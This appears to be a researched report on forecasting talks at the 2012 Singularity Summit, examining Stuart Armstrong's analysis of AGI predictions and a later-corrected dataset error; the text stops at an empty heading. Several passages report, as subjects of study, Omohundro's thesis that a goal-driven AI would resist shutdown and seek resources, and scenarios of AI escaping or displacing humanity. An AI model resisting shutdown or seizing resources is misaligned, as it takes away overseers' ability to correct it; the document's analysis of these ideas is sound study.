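# Rationality and AI-prediction talks at the 2012 Singularity Summit

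## What was the 2012 Singularity Summit, and what was Luke Muehlhauser's part in it?

The Singularity Summit was an annual American conference on technology and the future of intelligence. The seventh took place in San Francisco on 13 and 14 October 2012. It was the last that the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit, ran before selling the conference. Three of the speakers discussed how to think about machines smarter than humans. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the institute, argued that such machines are possible and that people should take them seriously. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, argued that forecasts that give a date for their arrival deserve little trust. Julia Galef, who ran a new nonprofit that taught reasoning skills, urged people to train their own thinking.

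### The singularity and the Summit

The organisers' advance notice, reproduced in the blog post *Singularity Summit 2012* (2012), credited the term "singularity" to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, and defined it as greater-than-human intelligence, whether in computers or in augmented humans. People who use the word usually also expect very rapid change to follow. They reason that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdoes people at intellectual work will also outdo them at designing machines. It can then build a successor better than itself, which can do the same again. The starting point is artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, a machine able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. The argument assumes that each machine gains enough ability to manage the next round of improvement. If the rounds get harder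 faster than the designers get smarter, progress slows.

The Singularity Institute, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel founded the Summit at Stanford University in 2006, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) after selling the Summit. The conference stayed in the San Francisco Bay Area until 2008 and then alternated between there and New York. The institute used it to build a movement by attracting supporters and, with luck, future researchers.

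Speakers at earlier summits included sceptics. In 2007 the roboticist Rodney Brooks gave a talk titled "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event", and in 2008 Kurzweil debated the science journalist John Horgan. Prediction and human error, which Armstrong and Galef took up in 2012, had also been regular subjects. The 2009 summit had one talk comparing forecasts of technological progress, another on how society identifies experts, and a third, by the institute's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, on cognitive biases and giant risks.

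Reason (2007), reporting on the second Singularity Summit, described Ben Goertzel's plan to release self-improving AI "babies" into virtual worlds such as Second Life. It also raised the question of what would keep an AI with superhuman intelligence and a teenage boy's morals from getting out onto the Web. Forbes (2009) reported that more than 800 people attended the Summit in New York, where a weekend ticket cost $498.

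The notice for the 2012 summit again advertised over 800 attendees. The institute later reported in MIRI's *November 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that over 600 had attended, at the Masonic auditorium on Nob Hill. According to a press report reposted on Lifeboat Foundation's *Circa 2012*, the audience included engineers from Google and IBM, hedge fund analysts and defence contractors.

Fewer than half of the seventeen items on the programme dealt directly with AI. A talk-by-talk guide, also titled *Singularity Summit 2012* (2012), recounts how the animal scientist Temple Grandin used the Fukushima nuclear disaster to show that people inside a system can miss its most obvious flaws. The psychologist Steven Pinker linked a historical decline in violence to the spread of literacy. Other speakers covered viruses, ageing and personal genomics.

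Kurzweil gave the keynote on Saturday afternoon. He spoke without a script for over an hour and argued that computing power was growing exponentially alongside life expectancy and income, according to Fight Aging!'s *Reporting on the 2012 Singularity Summit* (2012). Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, showed a system that had sorted images from YouTube videos into kinds of objects with no direction from its programmers.

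The speakers disagreed about how a singularity would come about and what would count as one. Vinge talked about people using computers as external supplements to their brains. The economist Robin Hanson imagined a society of minds created by whole-brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and running a model of it on a computer. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell redefined the singularity as the appearance of a machine that crosses "the barrier of meaning", and proposed to get there by teaching computers visual concepts that they could reuse as analogies. Forecasts of when "the singularity" will happen are therefore comparable only if they refer to the same event.

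### Three organisations, one circle

Muehlhauser, Armstrong and Galef came from three different but close organisations. Yudkowsky had founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. In a Reddit question-and-answer session in August 2012, Muehlhauser called it the largest organisation devoted to making smarter-than-human AI safe and "friendly", and said it was basically a mathematics research institute plus an advocacy group.

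Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University. The moderator of his talk *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) told the audience that his background was in mathematics and computational biochemistry. According to MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Singularity Institute researchers had collected the AI predictions used in the talk, and Armstrong analysed them with Kaj Sotala, whom the institute had just hired as a research fellow. The researcher Daniel Dewey held positions at both institutes. When FHI organised a conference on the effects of AGI that December, the Singularity Institute offered a $1,000 prize for the best paper on AGI safety.

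Galef's organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), grew out of the institute. In September 2012 CFAR was still splitting off, and by December it was separate and preparing its own fundraiser. Galef co-founded it and served as its president until 2016, according to EA Forum's *Julia Galef*.

So the speakers in all three talks were colleagues. They all thought the long-term future of AI was worth careful study, but their agreement is weak evidence that it is, since that belief had brought them together.

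### Muehlhauser and "The Singularity, Promise and Peril"

Muehlhauser joined the institute as a researcher in 2011 and soon became its executive director, according to *Luke Muehlhauser Discusses The Singularity And Super-Human AI* (2012), from the technology site 33rd Square. Before that he had hosted a podcast, *Conversations from the Pale Blue Dot*. At the institute he ran a rationality training camp with his colleague Anna Salamon and led the writing of the strategic plan. He had no university degree and had grown up as a pastor's son in northern Minnesota before leaving religion for atheism and science. He discussed this history with the interviewer Danaylov (2012) in *Luke Muehlhauser*.

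Muehlhauser hosted the Summit as head of the institute that organised it, although Nathan Labenz gave the opening remarks. Muehlhauser's own talk, "The Singularity, Promise and Peril", followed Galef's on the first day. This report's outline of the talk and its few quotations come from short summaries that the institute and 33rd Square published a few weeks later.

Muehlhauser based his talk on the claim that intelligence is the source of all technology. The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke had written that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic, and Muehlhauser changed one word to make it "Any sufficiently advanced intelligence is indistinguishable from magic." If human intelligence accounts for everything from the plough to the computer, then a much greater intelligence should produce things that people could neither foresee nor readily understand. The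 idea was already familiar at the Summit. Salamon's 2009 talk, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, also began with intelligence as the source of technology, then discussed what happens when smart designers make smarter ones.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly raised a well-known objection on this point in a 2008 blog post called "Thinkism". He argued that thinking is only part of research. Cells metabolise at their own pace, so a superhuman mind trying to extend human life would still have to wait for its experiments. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) summarised a late 2012 reply by Michael Anissimov, the institute's media director, who argued that a smarter researcher could have better insights, break problems into parts, and run a huge number of experiments faster and at the same time.

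The reply works well where experiments are independent of each other, but less well where one long observation has to finish before the next can start, as in a study of how people age over decades. Kelly's objection therefore supports a limit on how fast "magic" could arrive in some fields, but it is much weaker against Muehlhauser's broader claim that greater intelligence would eventually produce it.

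Muehlhauser also disagreed with people who think superhuman AI will never be achieved. He warned that anyone who predicts what machines can't do is "going to end up on the wrong side of history". The argument is that such predictions deserve suspicion because people have often declared a task beyond machines and then watched a machine do it.

The next morning the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a Nobel laureate known for his work on errors of judgment, happened to supply an example. Speaking by Skype in *Q&A*, Kahneman (2012) recalled a logician who had taught him. When someone asked the logician when a computer would understand language, he answered, "Never. And by 'never' I mean at least 20 years."

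The track record is a good reason to distrust "never", but it provides little evidence about "soon", and Kahneman was just as wary of confidence that the singularity would come soon. He had grave doubts about long-term prediction of any kind. He said that people judge a story about the future by how coherent it is and how hard they find it to imagine another, and that such stories have almost always turned out wrong. He found the singularity scenario especially appealing as a story because it looks inevitable, but added that "inevitable things don't always happen". His warning also applies to Muehlhauser's argument, since the step from intelligence to technology to still greater intelligence makes a very coherent story.

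A sceptic can also make a narrower claim than "never", which the argument from track record does not address. The biologist P.Z. Myers wrote of whole-brain emulation that year, "It won't work. It can't." Anissimov conceded that Myers had a point about scanning a living brain with existing technology, but replied that the idea covers many other ways of scanning. Their dispute is about a particular method, so only evidence about that method can settle it.

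The institute's summary mentions that Muehlhauser discussed risks and remedies but gives no details. Other work from the time makes clear what he and his colleagues had in mind. The December newsletter describes an advanced AI that can build its own robots and displaces human civilisation as a side effect, because it uses up resources that people need to survive, such as carbon, oxygen or physical space. This can happen even if the AI isn't hostile, as long as its goals leave people out.

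Muehlhauser sorted the possible responses into three kinds in a post on Less Wrong, a discussion site the institute had used to build its community. Some people could do supporting work, such as earning money to pay for research. Others could study strategy, to understand the problem better. The rest could work on it directly, through technical research or political action.

The technical research was called "Friendly AI", and one of his earlier articles listed some of its open problems. One is how to keep an AI's utility function, the rule by which it ranks outcomes, stable when its basic picture of the world changes. Suppose someone builds a machine to protect people, and the machine then adopts a theory of physics in which "person" is not a basic category. Its builders need the goal to carry over into the new theory, and in 2012 nobody knew how to guarantee that.

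### Sure that it will come, unsure when

Armstrong told the same audience that nobody can date the arrival of AGI with any confidence. Muehlhauser had already taken a similar position in "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", a 2012 chapter he wrote with Salamon. The institute's December newsletter linked the chapter's conclusion to Armstrong's: nobody can say with confidence that AI is near or that it is far off. The sensible response is to widen the range of dates one considers plausible and plan for all of them.

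Doubt of this kind is compatible with the talk. Suppose, for illustration, that someone is 90% sure AGI will arrive within 150 years but has no idea when, and so spreads that 90% evenly over the whole period. Each decade then gets only 6%. This person can be confident that AGI will arrive while knowing almost nothing about when, and can argue against the claim that it will never arrive without forecasting a date.

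Muehlhauser also went further than the chapter. In January 2012 he told Danaylov, "Superhuman AI is coming this century. By default, it will be disastrous for humanity." The person in the illustration, counting from 2012, would put the chance of AGI by 2100 at about 53%. Saying that it "is coming" requires some further reason to think the earlier dates are likelier, and the chapter advised modesty about that. Muehlhauser made the remark in a spoken interview, and it led straight into an appeal for donations and research help. But it is still a loose timeline prediction, and Armstrong's doubts apply to it as much as to anyone else's.

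### The sale of the Summit

In November 2012 the Singularity Institute was still telling readers to watch for news of the next Summit. In December it announced that Singularity University had acquired the conference. As part of the deal, the institute agreed to change its name to reduce confusion between the two brands, and it was to remain a co-producer of the Summit in some later years. Most of the money from the sale went into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team rather than to day-to-day operations.

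Muehlhauser presented the sale as the end of a twelve-year phase in which the institute had largely worked on building a movement, through the Summit, Less Wrong and other projects. He wrote that it now had enough supporters to find qualified researchers, if it could afford to hire them. He called this "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research", and planned to spend a much larger share of the institute's funds on research in 2013.

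The institute had already tried the new approach. For a week in November, Yudkowsky and three others, including Paul Christiano, worked on a single mathematical problem in Friendly AI at its Berkeley headquarters. They judged their results to be equivalent to one to three papers.

MIRI's archive of Summit talks covers every year from 2006 to 2012 and lists nothing later, although the same page describes the conference as a continuing co-production with Singularity University. The archive contains no evidence that the planned co-production led to another Summit under the old name, but it might not include an event that Singularity University held on its own.

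## What did Stuart Armstrong say about predicting AI?

On the second day of the Summit, after Kahneman's interview, Armstrong asked how good AGI forecasts should be, given the methods available, and how good they have been. He began with two failed predictions, one optimistic and one skeptical. By his account, the scientists who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 to found the field of AI expected a few months' work to produce something close to AGI. Nine years later, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus claimed that AI had nearly reached its limit. Armstrong then showed a forecast that AGI was 15 to 25 years away and asked the audience to think about who had made it. Various people had made that forecast in 2012, 2011, 2010 and other years, going back much further than 25 years.

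### Why expert opinion is weak evidence

Armstrong showed a cartoon from the web comic xkcd that orders academic fields by purity, and said the same order ranks them by the quality of their predictions. Physicists predict more reliably than sociologists because they have better methods. Some fields can deduce their results, others can run experiments of varying rigour, and historians can only look at past examples. He ranked AGI forecasters last because nobody had built an AGI, so they had no examples and had to rely on expert opinion.

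Armstrong argued that experts in such a field are not always humble, quoting the economist Paul Krugman and an economist from the rival Chicago school dismissing each other's work. At least one of them must be overconfident, and an outsider who wants to learn from them can't tell which. The economists can't easily tell either, because each sees his own conclusion as reasonable and notices bias only in his opponent. Armstrong concluded that people should treat their opponents' opinions as just as likely to be right as their own, unless some objective criterion separates them.

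That rule is harsh, and a lot depends on what counts as objective. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh suggested a few criteria, such as a good track record and a willingness to make clear, falsifiable statements. They admitted that deciding whether an expert has these qualities usually takes subjective judgement too.

In the talk, Armstrong relied on the psychologist James Shanteau's work on when experts perform well. Shanteau's main result was that performance depends more on the task than on the person. Experts do well on repetitive tasks with stable material and objective ways to analyse it, but badly on one-off tasks that involve changing conditions or human behaviour. Armstrong picked out three conditions as especially important: the experts agree with each other, they can break the problem into parts, and, most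 important of all, they get feedback.

AGI forecasting usually fails all three. Experts disagree by decades, few break the problem into parts, and someone who predicts AGI in 2040 may have to wait until 2040 to learn whether the prediction was any good. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the only clearly favourable item on Shanteau's list was that people expect forecasters to make some errors.

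Kahneman had recommended similar checks that morning. He said that before trusting an expert, people should ask whether the subject allows expertise and whether the expert has had a decent chance to learn from feedback. He added that feedback is worst where decisions matter most. For example, an economic policy takes years to work, and by then so many other things have changed that economists argue about what caused what.

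People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman once told flight instructors in the Israeli Air Force that praise works better than punishment. One of them objected that cadets usually did better after he screamed at them for a bad manoeuvre, and worse after he praised a good one. But an unusually bad performance tends to be followed by a better one whatever the instructor does. An AGI forecaster could draw an equally mistaken conclusion from one spectacular success.

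### Grind and insight

Individual forecasters can improve their chances of being right by breaking the problem into parts. Armstrong thought most of them instead solved an easier problem than the one they set out to solve. His colleagues at FHI distinguished between "grind", which is progress that comes if enough people work for long enough, and "insight", which requires a new idea.

Armstrong's example of grind was a Michael Bay blockbuster. A producer, artists, actors and marketers do a certain amount of work to produce a film. Anyone can estimate how long the next one will take, including likely delays, by looking at earlier films. As an example of insight, he asked whether anybody could guess when someone would solve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

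Armstrong complained that many AGI forecasters predict insight while pretending to predict grind. The most common type of forecast was "Moore's law, hence AGI". Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. The forecaster picks some measure of the brain, such as its number of synapses or an equivalent in operations per second, extends the trend until computers match it, and predicts AGI for that year. Armstrong accepted that the trend was predictable, but objected that the forecaster still hasn't explained how anyone would get from a sufficiently powerful computer to an AGI.

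Armstrong and colleagues pointed out that a forecaster who relies on grind first has to show that grind is enough, so the argument doesn't make every forecast based on grind better than one based on insight. They also treated the distinction between the two as a matter of degree.

### The Riemann hypothesis, fourteen years later

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it.

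Forecasters had expected a much longer wait. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, reported that the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035 only days before the announcement, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 a month earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote that the Metaculus estimate had been in the 2040s as recently as July. He cautioned that many forecasters there don't keep their numbers up to date, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

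This is good support for Armstrong's claim that it is hard to predict when an insight will come, even shortly beforehand. Some people responded that the problem must have been easier than everyone thought. That may be true, but nobody could have used it to make a forecast.

It is still a single case, and Armstrong chose it because it was extreme. Forecasters may do better with groups of problems. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Forecasters gave a 58% chance of "yes" on Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* They favored the correct outcome, even though forecasters on the same site expected the Riemann hypothesis itself to be solved much later.

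The proof also blurs the distinction between grind and insight. In the statement Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he steered the work towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. By his timeline, a proof of a more general hypothesis followed on 16 November, less than six weeks after OpenAI announced a related result on 6 October. If companies can produce new ideas by building and running larger AI systems, part of what Armstrong called insight starts to depend on money and computing power, which are easier to forecast. But the people who misjudged when this proof would come already knew that AI was improving quickly at mathematics, and knowing that didn't help them much with the date.

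### Was computing power a better guide than he allowed?

The best-known later forecast of the "Moore's law" type is Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report from the early 2020s. Cotra used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation AGI would need, then projected when someone would be able and willing to pay for it. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander credits the report with predicting the AI boom and with being right about the scaling hypothesis, the idea that AI systems keep improving as developers give them more computing power and data. But he no longer finds the report's forecast of AGI around the 2050s plausible, and says most current estimates range from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

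A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* quotes Alexander's explanation of the error. Cotra and another forecaster, Davidson, were close on how much companies would spend and how much computation a dollar would buy, but they badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. Algorithms, which determine how much a developer gets out of the same hardware, improved by 200% a year.

Computing power was a better guide than Armstrong allowed, since the hardware trend was the part of the 2012 forecast that worked. The dates were wrong largely because new methods, which are closer to insight than to hardware, came sooner than forecasters expected. *Contra Alexander's half defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) adds that the hard part is estimating how much computing power AGI requires. Armstrong complained about roughly the same gap, and better hardware projections haven't closed it.

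### Wider error bars

Armstrong then examined the 95 timeline predictions in the Singularity Institute's database of past predictions. He found no convergence among them and no visible difference between experts and non-experts. About a third put AGI 15 to 25 years ahead. He found no real evidence for the Maes–Garreau law, the folk claim that people predict AGI will arrive just before they die. A spreadsheet error affected one of the study's main findings.

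Armstrong advised people to spread their uncertainty over a wide range of dates. Someone who is sure that AGI will arrive in 2040 is saying that almost all the other experts are wrong, which Armstrong thought would take an extraordinary amount of evidence. Someone who treats 2040 as a rough guess contradicts fewer of them. This argument fits awkwardly with the rest of the talk, though, because if the experts are only guessing, there is little harm in disagreeing with them, and the spread of their guesses needn't match how uncertain people ought to be.

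Armstrong thought the best timeline forecasts were those for whole-brain emulation. Forecasters can consider each step separately, from slicing and scanning the brain to running the model, and argue that emulation needs hard work more than new ideas. They also get some feedback along the way, and there are several routes to the same goal.

Armstrong's colleague Anders Sandberg had simulated when emulation might arrive under three scenarios. He used the Monte Carlo method, repeatedly drawing random values for the uncertain quantities and recording the resulting dates. The dates ranged over the entire century. Armstrong reasoned that if the best available forecast was that uncertain, most others should be at least as uncertain.

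That was sensible advice in 2012, but the simulations covered only one route to AGI, and another could be much quicker. Forecasters can also narrow their ranges as evidence comes in, and the range Alexander described in 2026 is far narrower than a century.

### What AGI will be like

Armstrong thought people could say more about how AGIs would behave than about when they would arrive. He thought the most useful work on their behavior came from philosophy, which he expected to surprise the computer scientists in the room. But he said philosophers, like other experts, are massively overconfident, so their claims need caveats before anyone uses them.

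Armstrong gave the example of a philosopher who claims that Gödel's theorem proves AGI impossible. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it can't prove. Armstrong reduced the philosopher's claim to a warning that self-reference might cause problems for an AGI. Similarly, Dreyfus's argument that computers can't cope with ambiguity becomes true once someone adds "using 1965 AI approaches".

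Armstrong named the philosophical claim he found most useful the "Omohundro–Yudkowsky thesis", after Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Its strong form is that "behaving dangerously is a generic behavior for high-intelligence AGIs". Armstrong called this a massive oversimplification, but useful in the way supply and demand curves are in economics. He weakened it to "Many AGI designs have the potential for unexpected dangerous behavior" and added that "AGI programmers should demonstrate to moderate skeptics that their design is safe."

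Armstrong and colleagues examined Omohundro's version of the argument more closely. Omohundro imagined a superintelligent chess computer whose only goal is to play well. It would still have reasons to improve itself, resist being switched off and acquire more resources, because all of these would help it win. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was strong evidence that an AI could develop such drives, but they were less convinced that it would be very likely to.

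They doubted the strong thesis partly because many people turn down power and make no effort to become more rational, and anyone who holds the thesis has to explain why AIs would be different. They also questioned what Omohundro drew from a theorem about agents whose choices don't fit the pattern of maximising expected utility. Others can exploit such an agent by leading it into predictable losses, and Omohundro inferred that an AI would turn itself into a utility maximiser to avoid this. They replied that people are exploitable in theory but rarely lose much in practice, and that an AI might decide that rewriting its own goals was the bigger risk.

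The weak thesis holds up well, but this supports philosophy less than Armstrong suggested. He judged the timeline forecasts by their specific dates, but weakened the philosophical claims until there was little left to dispute. A forecaster can weaken a timeline too, since "some time in the next hundred years" is also hard to refute. The weakened thesis does have one practical advantage, because it gives a designer something to check.

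The demand that programmers convince sceptics before starting work also depends on the premise that an AGI could do enormous or irreversible harm. If it could, even a small chance of danger justifies putting the burden of proof on the designer. We don't usually demand this of the makers of ordinary products, though many of those products could also behave dangerously in unexpected ways. Much of the Summit audience probably took the premise for granted.

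But convincing a sceptic is a weak test of safety. A sceptic assessing a machine that nobody has built gets no feedback, has no earlier cases to compare it with, and might be won over by a good story. Armstrong and Kahneman distrusted expert opinion for the same reasons. Failing to convince a sceptic is more informative, because a designer who can't persuade even a moderate outsider has probably left something important unanswered.

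Armstrong asked why a programmer in that position would go ahead anyway. One possible answer is that a less careful rival will if they don't. If so, appealing to individual programmers won't be enough, and the demand would have to apply to all of them.

### Questions from the audience

The first questioner asked whether more uncertainty meant that AGI would probably come later than people thought. Armstrong said that it could also come sooner, because someone might have a crucial insight tomorrow. He gave his own 80% interval as "something like 5 to 100 years", or about 2017 to 2112, and the audience laughed. He said the estimate wasn't fully formalised. The midpoint of the interval is about 2064 using the arithmetic mean of 5 and 100 years, but about 2034 using the geometric mean.

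Another audience member suggested checking forecasts of narrower abilities, since the predicted dates for some had already passed. Armstrong agreed that someone who correctly predicts speech recognition or translation deserves more trust, but said they would still have to show that such abilities can be combined into an AGI.

A third questioner asked whether he had compared AGI forecasts with forecasts about other problems that had since been solved. He said he would like to but hadn't, because he had no convenient database for other fields. Someone else suggested using predictions about space travel from the late 1950s and early 1960s. The lack of a comparison was a serious gap, because without one nobody could tell whether AGI forecasters were unusually bad or about as bad as everyone else who predicts technology decades ahead.

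Armstrong also conceded that he hadn't sorted the predictions by what their makers meant by AGI. He had so few predictions that he kept any that were "in the vicinity". Some of the disagreement may therefore have come from different definitions of AGI, as the questioner suspected.

The last questioner thought that economic factors mattered more than technological ones, and mentioned the space race and the Human Genome Project. Armstrong replied that there was a strong case that AGI was held back by a lack of insights rather than a lack of people who wanted to build it. Later evidence gives the questioner's view more support than Armstrong did, since spending turned out to be one of the things that Cotra and Davidson forecast well.

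In a blog post about the talk, Armstrong wrote that if someone predicts a date for AI with great confidence, "we have every reason to think they're completely wrong". This is stronger than his argument allows, because lack of evidence is a reason to distrust the person's confidence, but the date could still be right by luck. Commenters on the post mostly complained that AI theorists had failed to explain why an AI would take any interest in people, and didn't discuss forecasting.

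### The 2014 case studies

Armstrong's paper with Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh expanded the talk's brief examples into five case studies: the Dartmouth proposal, Dreyfus's criticism, the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" argument, Ray Kurzweil's predictions and Omohundro's drives. Armstrong and his colleagues looked in each for claims that could be checked against events, and for the assumptions behind them. They drew predictions about which approaches to AI would fail even from Searle's argument, which is about whether a computer that behaves like a person understands anything.

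Kurzweil had a track record they could measure. They split the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book into 172 statements and had nine volunteers judge them, allowing each until 2011 to come true. The volunteers rated 42% true or weakly true. The authors considered this impressive for forecasts made ten years ahead, and took it as support for his method of extending trends in computing. They were less impressed by his judgement of himself, because one review he had commissioned scored him at 102 out of 108.

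The Dartmouth and Dreyfus cases raise a problem for the theory in Armstrong's talk. The Dartmouth organisers were leading experts who had practical experience of computers and had broken their problem into sensible parts. Their proposal was also more modest than Armstrong's summary of it at the Summit, promising only "a significant advance" on one or more problems over a summer. Dreyfus was an outsider who ridiculed the field. By the paper's own criteria, the organisers should have been more reliable, yet Dreyfus was right about much of what followed. The paper concludes that such criteria are worth using but provide only weak evidence.

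## Does the study behind Armstrong's talk hold up?

Armstrong's talk drew on a study that he and Sotala published late in 2012 as "How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To". The psychology of expertise gave them reasons to expect poor forecasts, and they tested that expectation against actual forecasts. Their best-known result, that experts and non-experts predict similar dates for AGI, came from a misread spreadsheet column. Several other results are sound, though some mean less than Armstrong suggested.

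### From 257 predictions to 95 dates

For the Singularity Institute, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950. Many didn't include a date for AGI's arrival. They were descriptions of what would follow if someone built it, proposals for building it, or arguments that nobody could. Armstrong and Sotala used the 95 that included a date.

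Armstrong turned each of these predictions into a single year, the "median human-level AI estimate". If a forecaster named a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. If they gave a range, he took the midpoint, and for a group of experts he took the median expert's answer. When someone gave a date only for partial AI or only for superintelligence, he used that date unadjusted, because the list had few of either, in roughly equal numbers.

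Some of this was guesswork, because a phrase like "within thirty years" could mean a range or an end date. Armstrong decided such cases by reading extracts from the source. AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, notes in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* that people who say "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean similar things, but Armstrong's method could put their predictions 50 years apart.

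AI Impacts cleaned up the database, mainly by removing duplicates, survey summaries and entries that weren't about general AI, which left 65 predictions. It also tried a different measure, the earliest year by which each person implied that AGI was more likely than not. The median prediction moved only from 2030 to 2037, but the mean moved from 2040 to 2067 because a few people gave very distant dates. The median therefore doesn't depend much on who reads the sources.

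### What the dates showed

The study's most secure result is that the predictions vary widely. Gaps of fifty years between them were common, and seven fell after 2100. Predictions that far apart can't all be right, so many must be badly wrong. But widely spread guesses can still centre on roughly the right date, and AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) concludes that the predictions may be fairly informative when taken together.

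Armstrong and Sotala also found that 34 of the 95 predictions, or 36%, put AGI 16 to 25 years ahead. One popular explanation is that forecasters choose a date about twenty years away because it makes their work seem relevant but comes too late to embarrass them during their career.

The predictors may simply have had a similar date in mind. Most of the predictions were made in the decade or two before the study, so a habit of saying "in twenty years" would look much the same as a shared belief in "around 2030". In a 2012 Less Wrong discussion of Armstrong and Sotala's paper, one commenter suspected that experts were converging on a date and proposed waiting to see whether they still said about 2040 once the 2020s arrived.

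The Singularity Institute said that the cluster appeared in predictions from the 1950s as well as the 2000s, but the early evidence is thin. In a review of past AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) noted that the collection had only three individual predictions from between 1971 and 1992, two of them by the same person.

To test the Maes–Garreau law, Armstrong and Sotala took 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. They compared the year each person predicted for AGI with the year that person could expect to die. If the law were true, most of the differences would be close to zero. Only 12 of the 55 (22%) were within five years of zero. Some of those may be coincidences, since a 60-year-old who expects to live to 80 and predicts AGI in twenty years will have a difference of zero.

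Armstrong and Sotala didn't work out how many near-matches to expect by chance, but AI Impacts tested the law in another way. If the law held, older people should predict shorter waits. In the cleaned database, the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, or practically zero. The law may describe a few individuals, but it doesn't hold in general.

### Why failed predictions look different

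Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012. Armstrong and Sotala thought these looked strikingly similar to the others, and inferred that newer predictions probably had the same faults.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* rejects this inference because short forecasts fail sooner than long ones. Suppose that every year from 1980 to 2009, one person predicts AGI in 10 years, another in 20 and another in 30. By the start of 2010, 20 of the ten-year forecasts have failed, along with 10 of the twenty-year forecasts and none of the thirty-year ones. The failed forecasts are much shorter on average than the full set, even though people's forecasting habits never changed. If the failed forecasts had resembled the full set, that would suggest that habits had changed.

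AI Impacts then compared old and new predictions directly and found similar waiting times in those from before and after 2000, which is a mild reason to distrust the newer predictions. But all six predictions from before 1980 had waiting times shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling above or below the median, all six would fall below it only 1.6% of the time.

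Some famous failed predictions are also less clear than they seem. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon may not have been predicting AGI in his often-quoted 1960 remark that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Muehlhauser points out that Simon went on to say people would keep an advantage in many jobs, including some manual and face-to-face work.

### The column that didn't record expertise

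Armstrong and Sotala compared 62 predictions by "experts" with 33 by "non-experts" and found almost the same pattern of waiting times. In May 2016 the AI Impacts researcher Katja Grace explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public data didn't record who was an expert. A set of columns recorded how each person arrived at their prediction, such as by a causal model, a philosophical argument or "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions had the "expert authority" label.

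The "expert" label seems to have covered experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts said. An expert who gave an argument or built a model could therefore end up among the "non-experts". Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, who both worked on AGI, were in that group, while the journalist Brad Darrach was among the "experts". Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three others appeared in both groups.

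The labels weren't random. Grace saw only about ten obviously doubtful entries, though another thirty or so were doubtful for other reasons. She still thought the groups were too mixed to learn much about experts from them. Armstrong and Sotala had accidentally shown that predictions based on expert authority look much like those based on something else. That isn't very surprising, because Kurzweil gives about the same date whether or not he mentions hardware trends.

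Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title. He had coded the data, and a misunderstanding between the authors about what his coding meant led to the false conclusion. Grace could catch the mistake because they had published their data.

Armstrong then regrouped the predictions using AI Impacts' cleaned data and its rough classification of the forecasters. He calculated the share of each group that put AGI 10 to 25 years away and the share that put it more than 75 years away.

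| Group | 10–25 years | Over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All groups | 36% | 22% |

The large differences between the groups rest on very few predictions. The percentages fit groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, which would make the 13% for "others" a single prediction. The gap between the two kinds of AI researcher is somewhat better supported. Among predictions made since 2000, the median was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. These figures can't show whether AGI researchers know something that their colleagues don't or whether optimists are more likely to go into AGI research.

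Armstrong thought that every group except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years away. The evidence for this is weaker than it was in 2012, because the overall share of predictions in that range is again 36%, but the range is now about fifteen years wide instead of ten.

The study no longer supports the claim that experts' predictions are indistinguishable from non-experts'. Such a similarity would have been weak evidence against expert forecasts anyway, because non-experts may get their dates from experts. Sotala argued that the broader case against these forecasts still holds, since experts disagree widely, many past predictions failed, and the psychology of expertise gives little reason to expect skill at this task. The regrouped data support his point about disagreement. About a quarter of the AI researchers outside AGI gave a timeline of 10 to 25 years, and nearly as many gave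 one of more than 75.

The institute's archived newsletter now includes a note that the paper's findings "are based on a dataset error". The note is too sweeping, because neither the overall scatter nor the Maes–Garreau test depended on the misread column.

### Who was in the database

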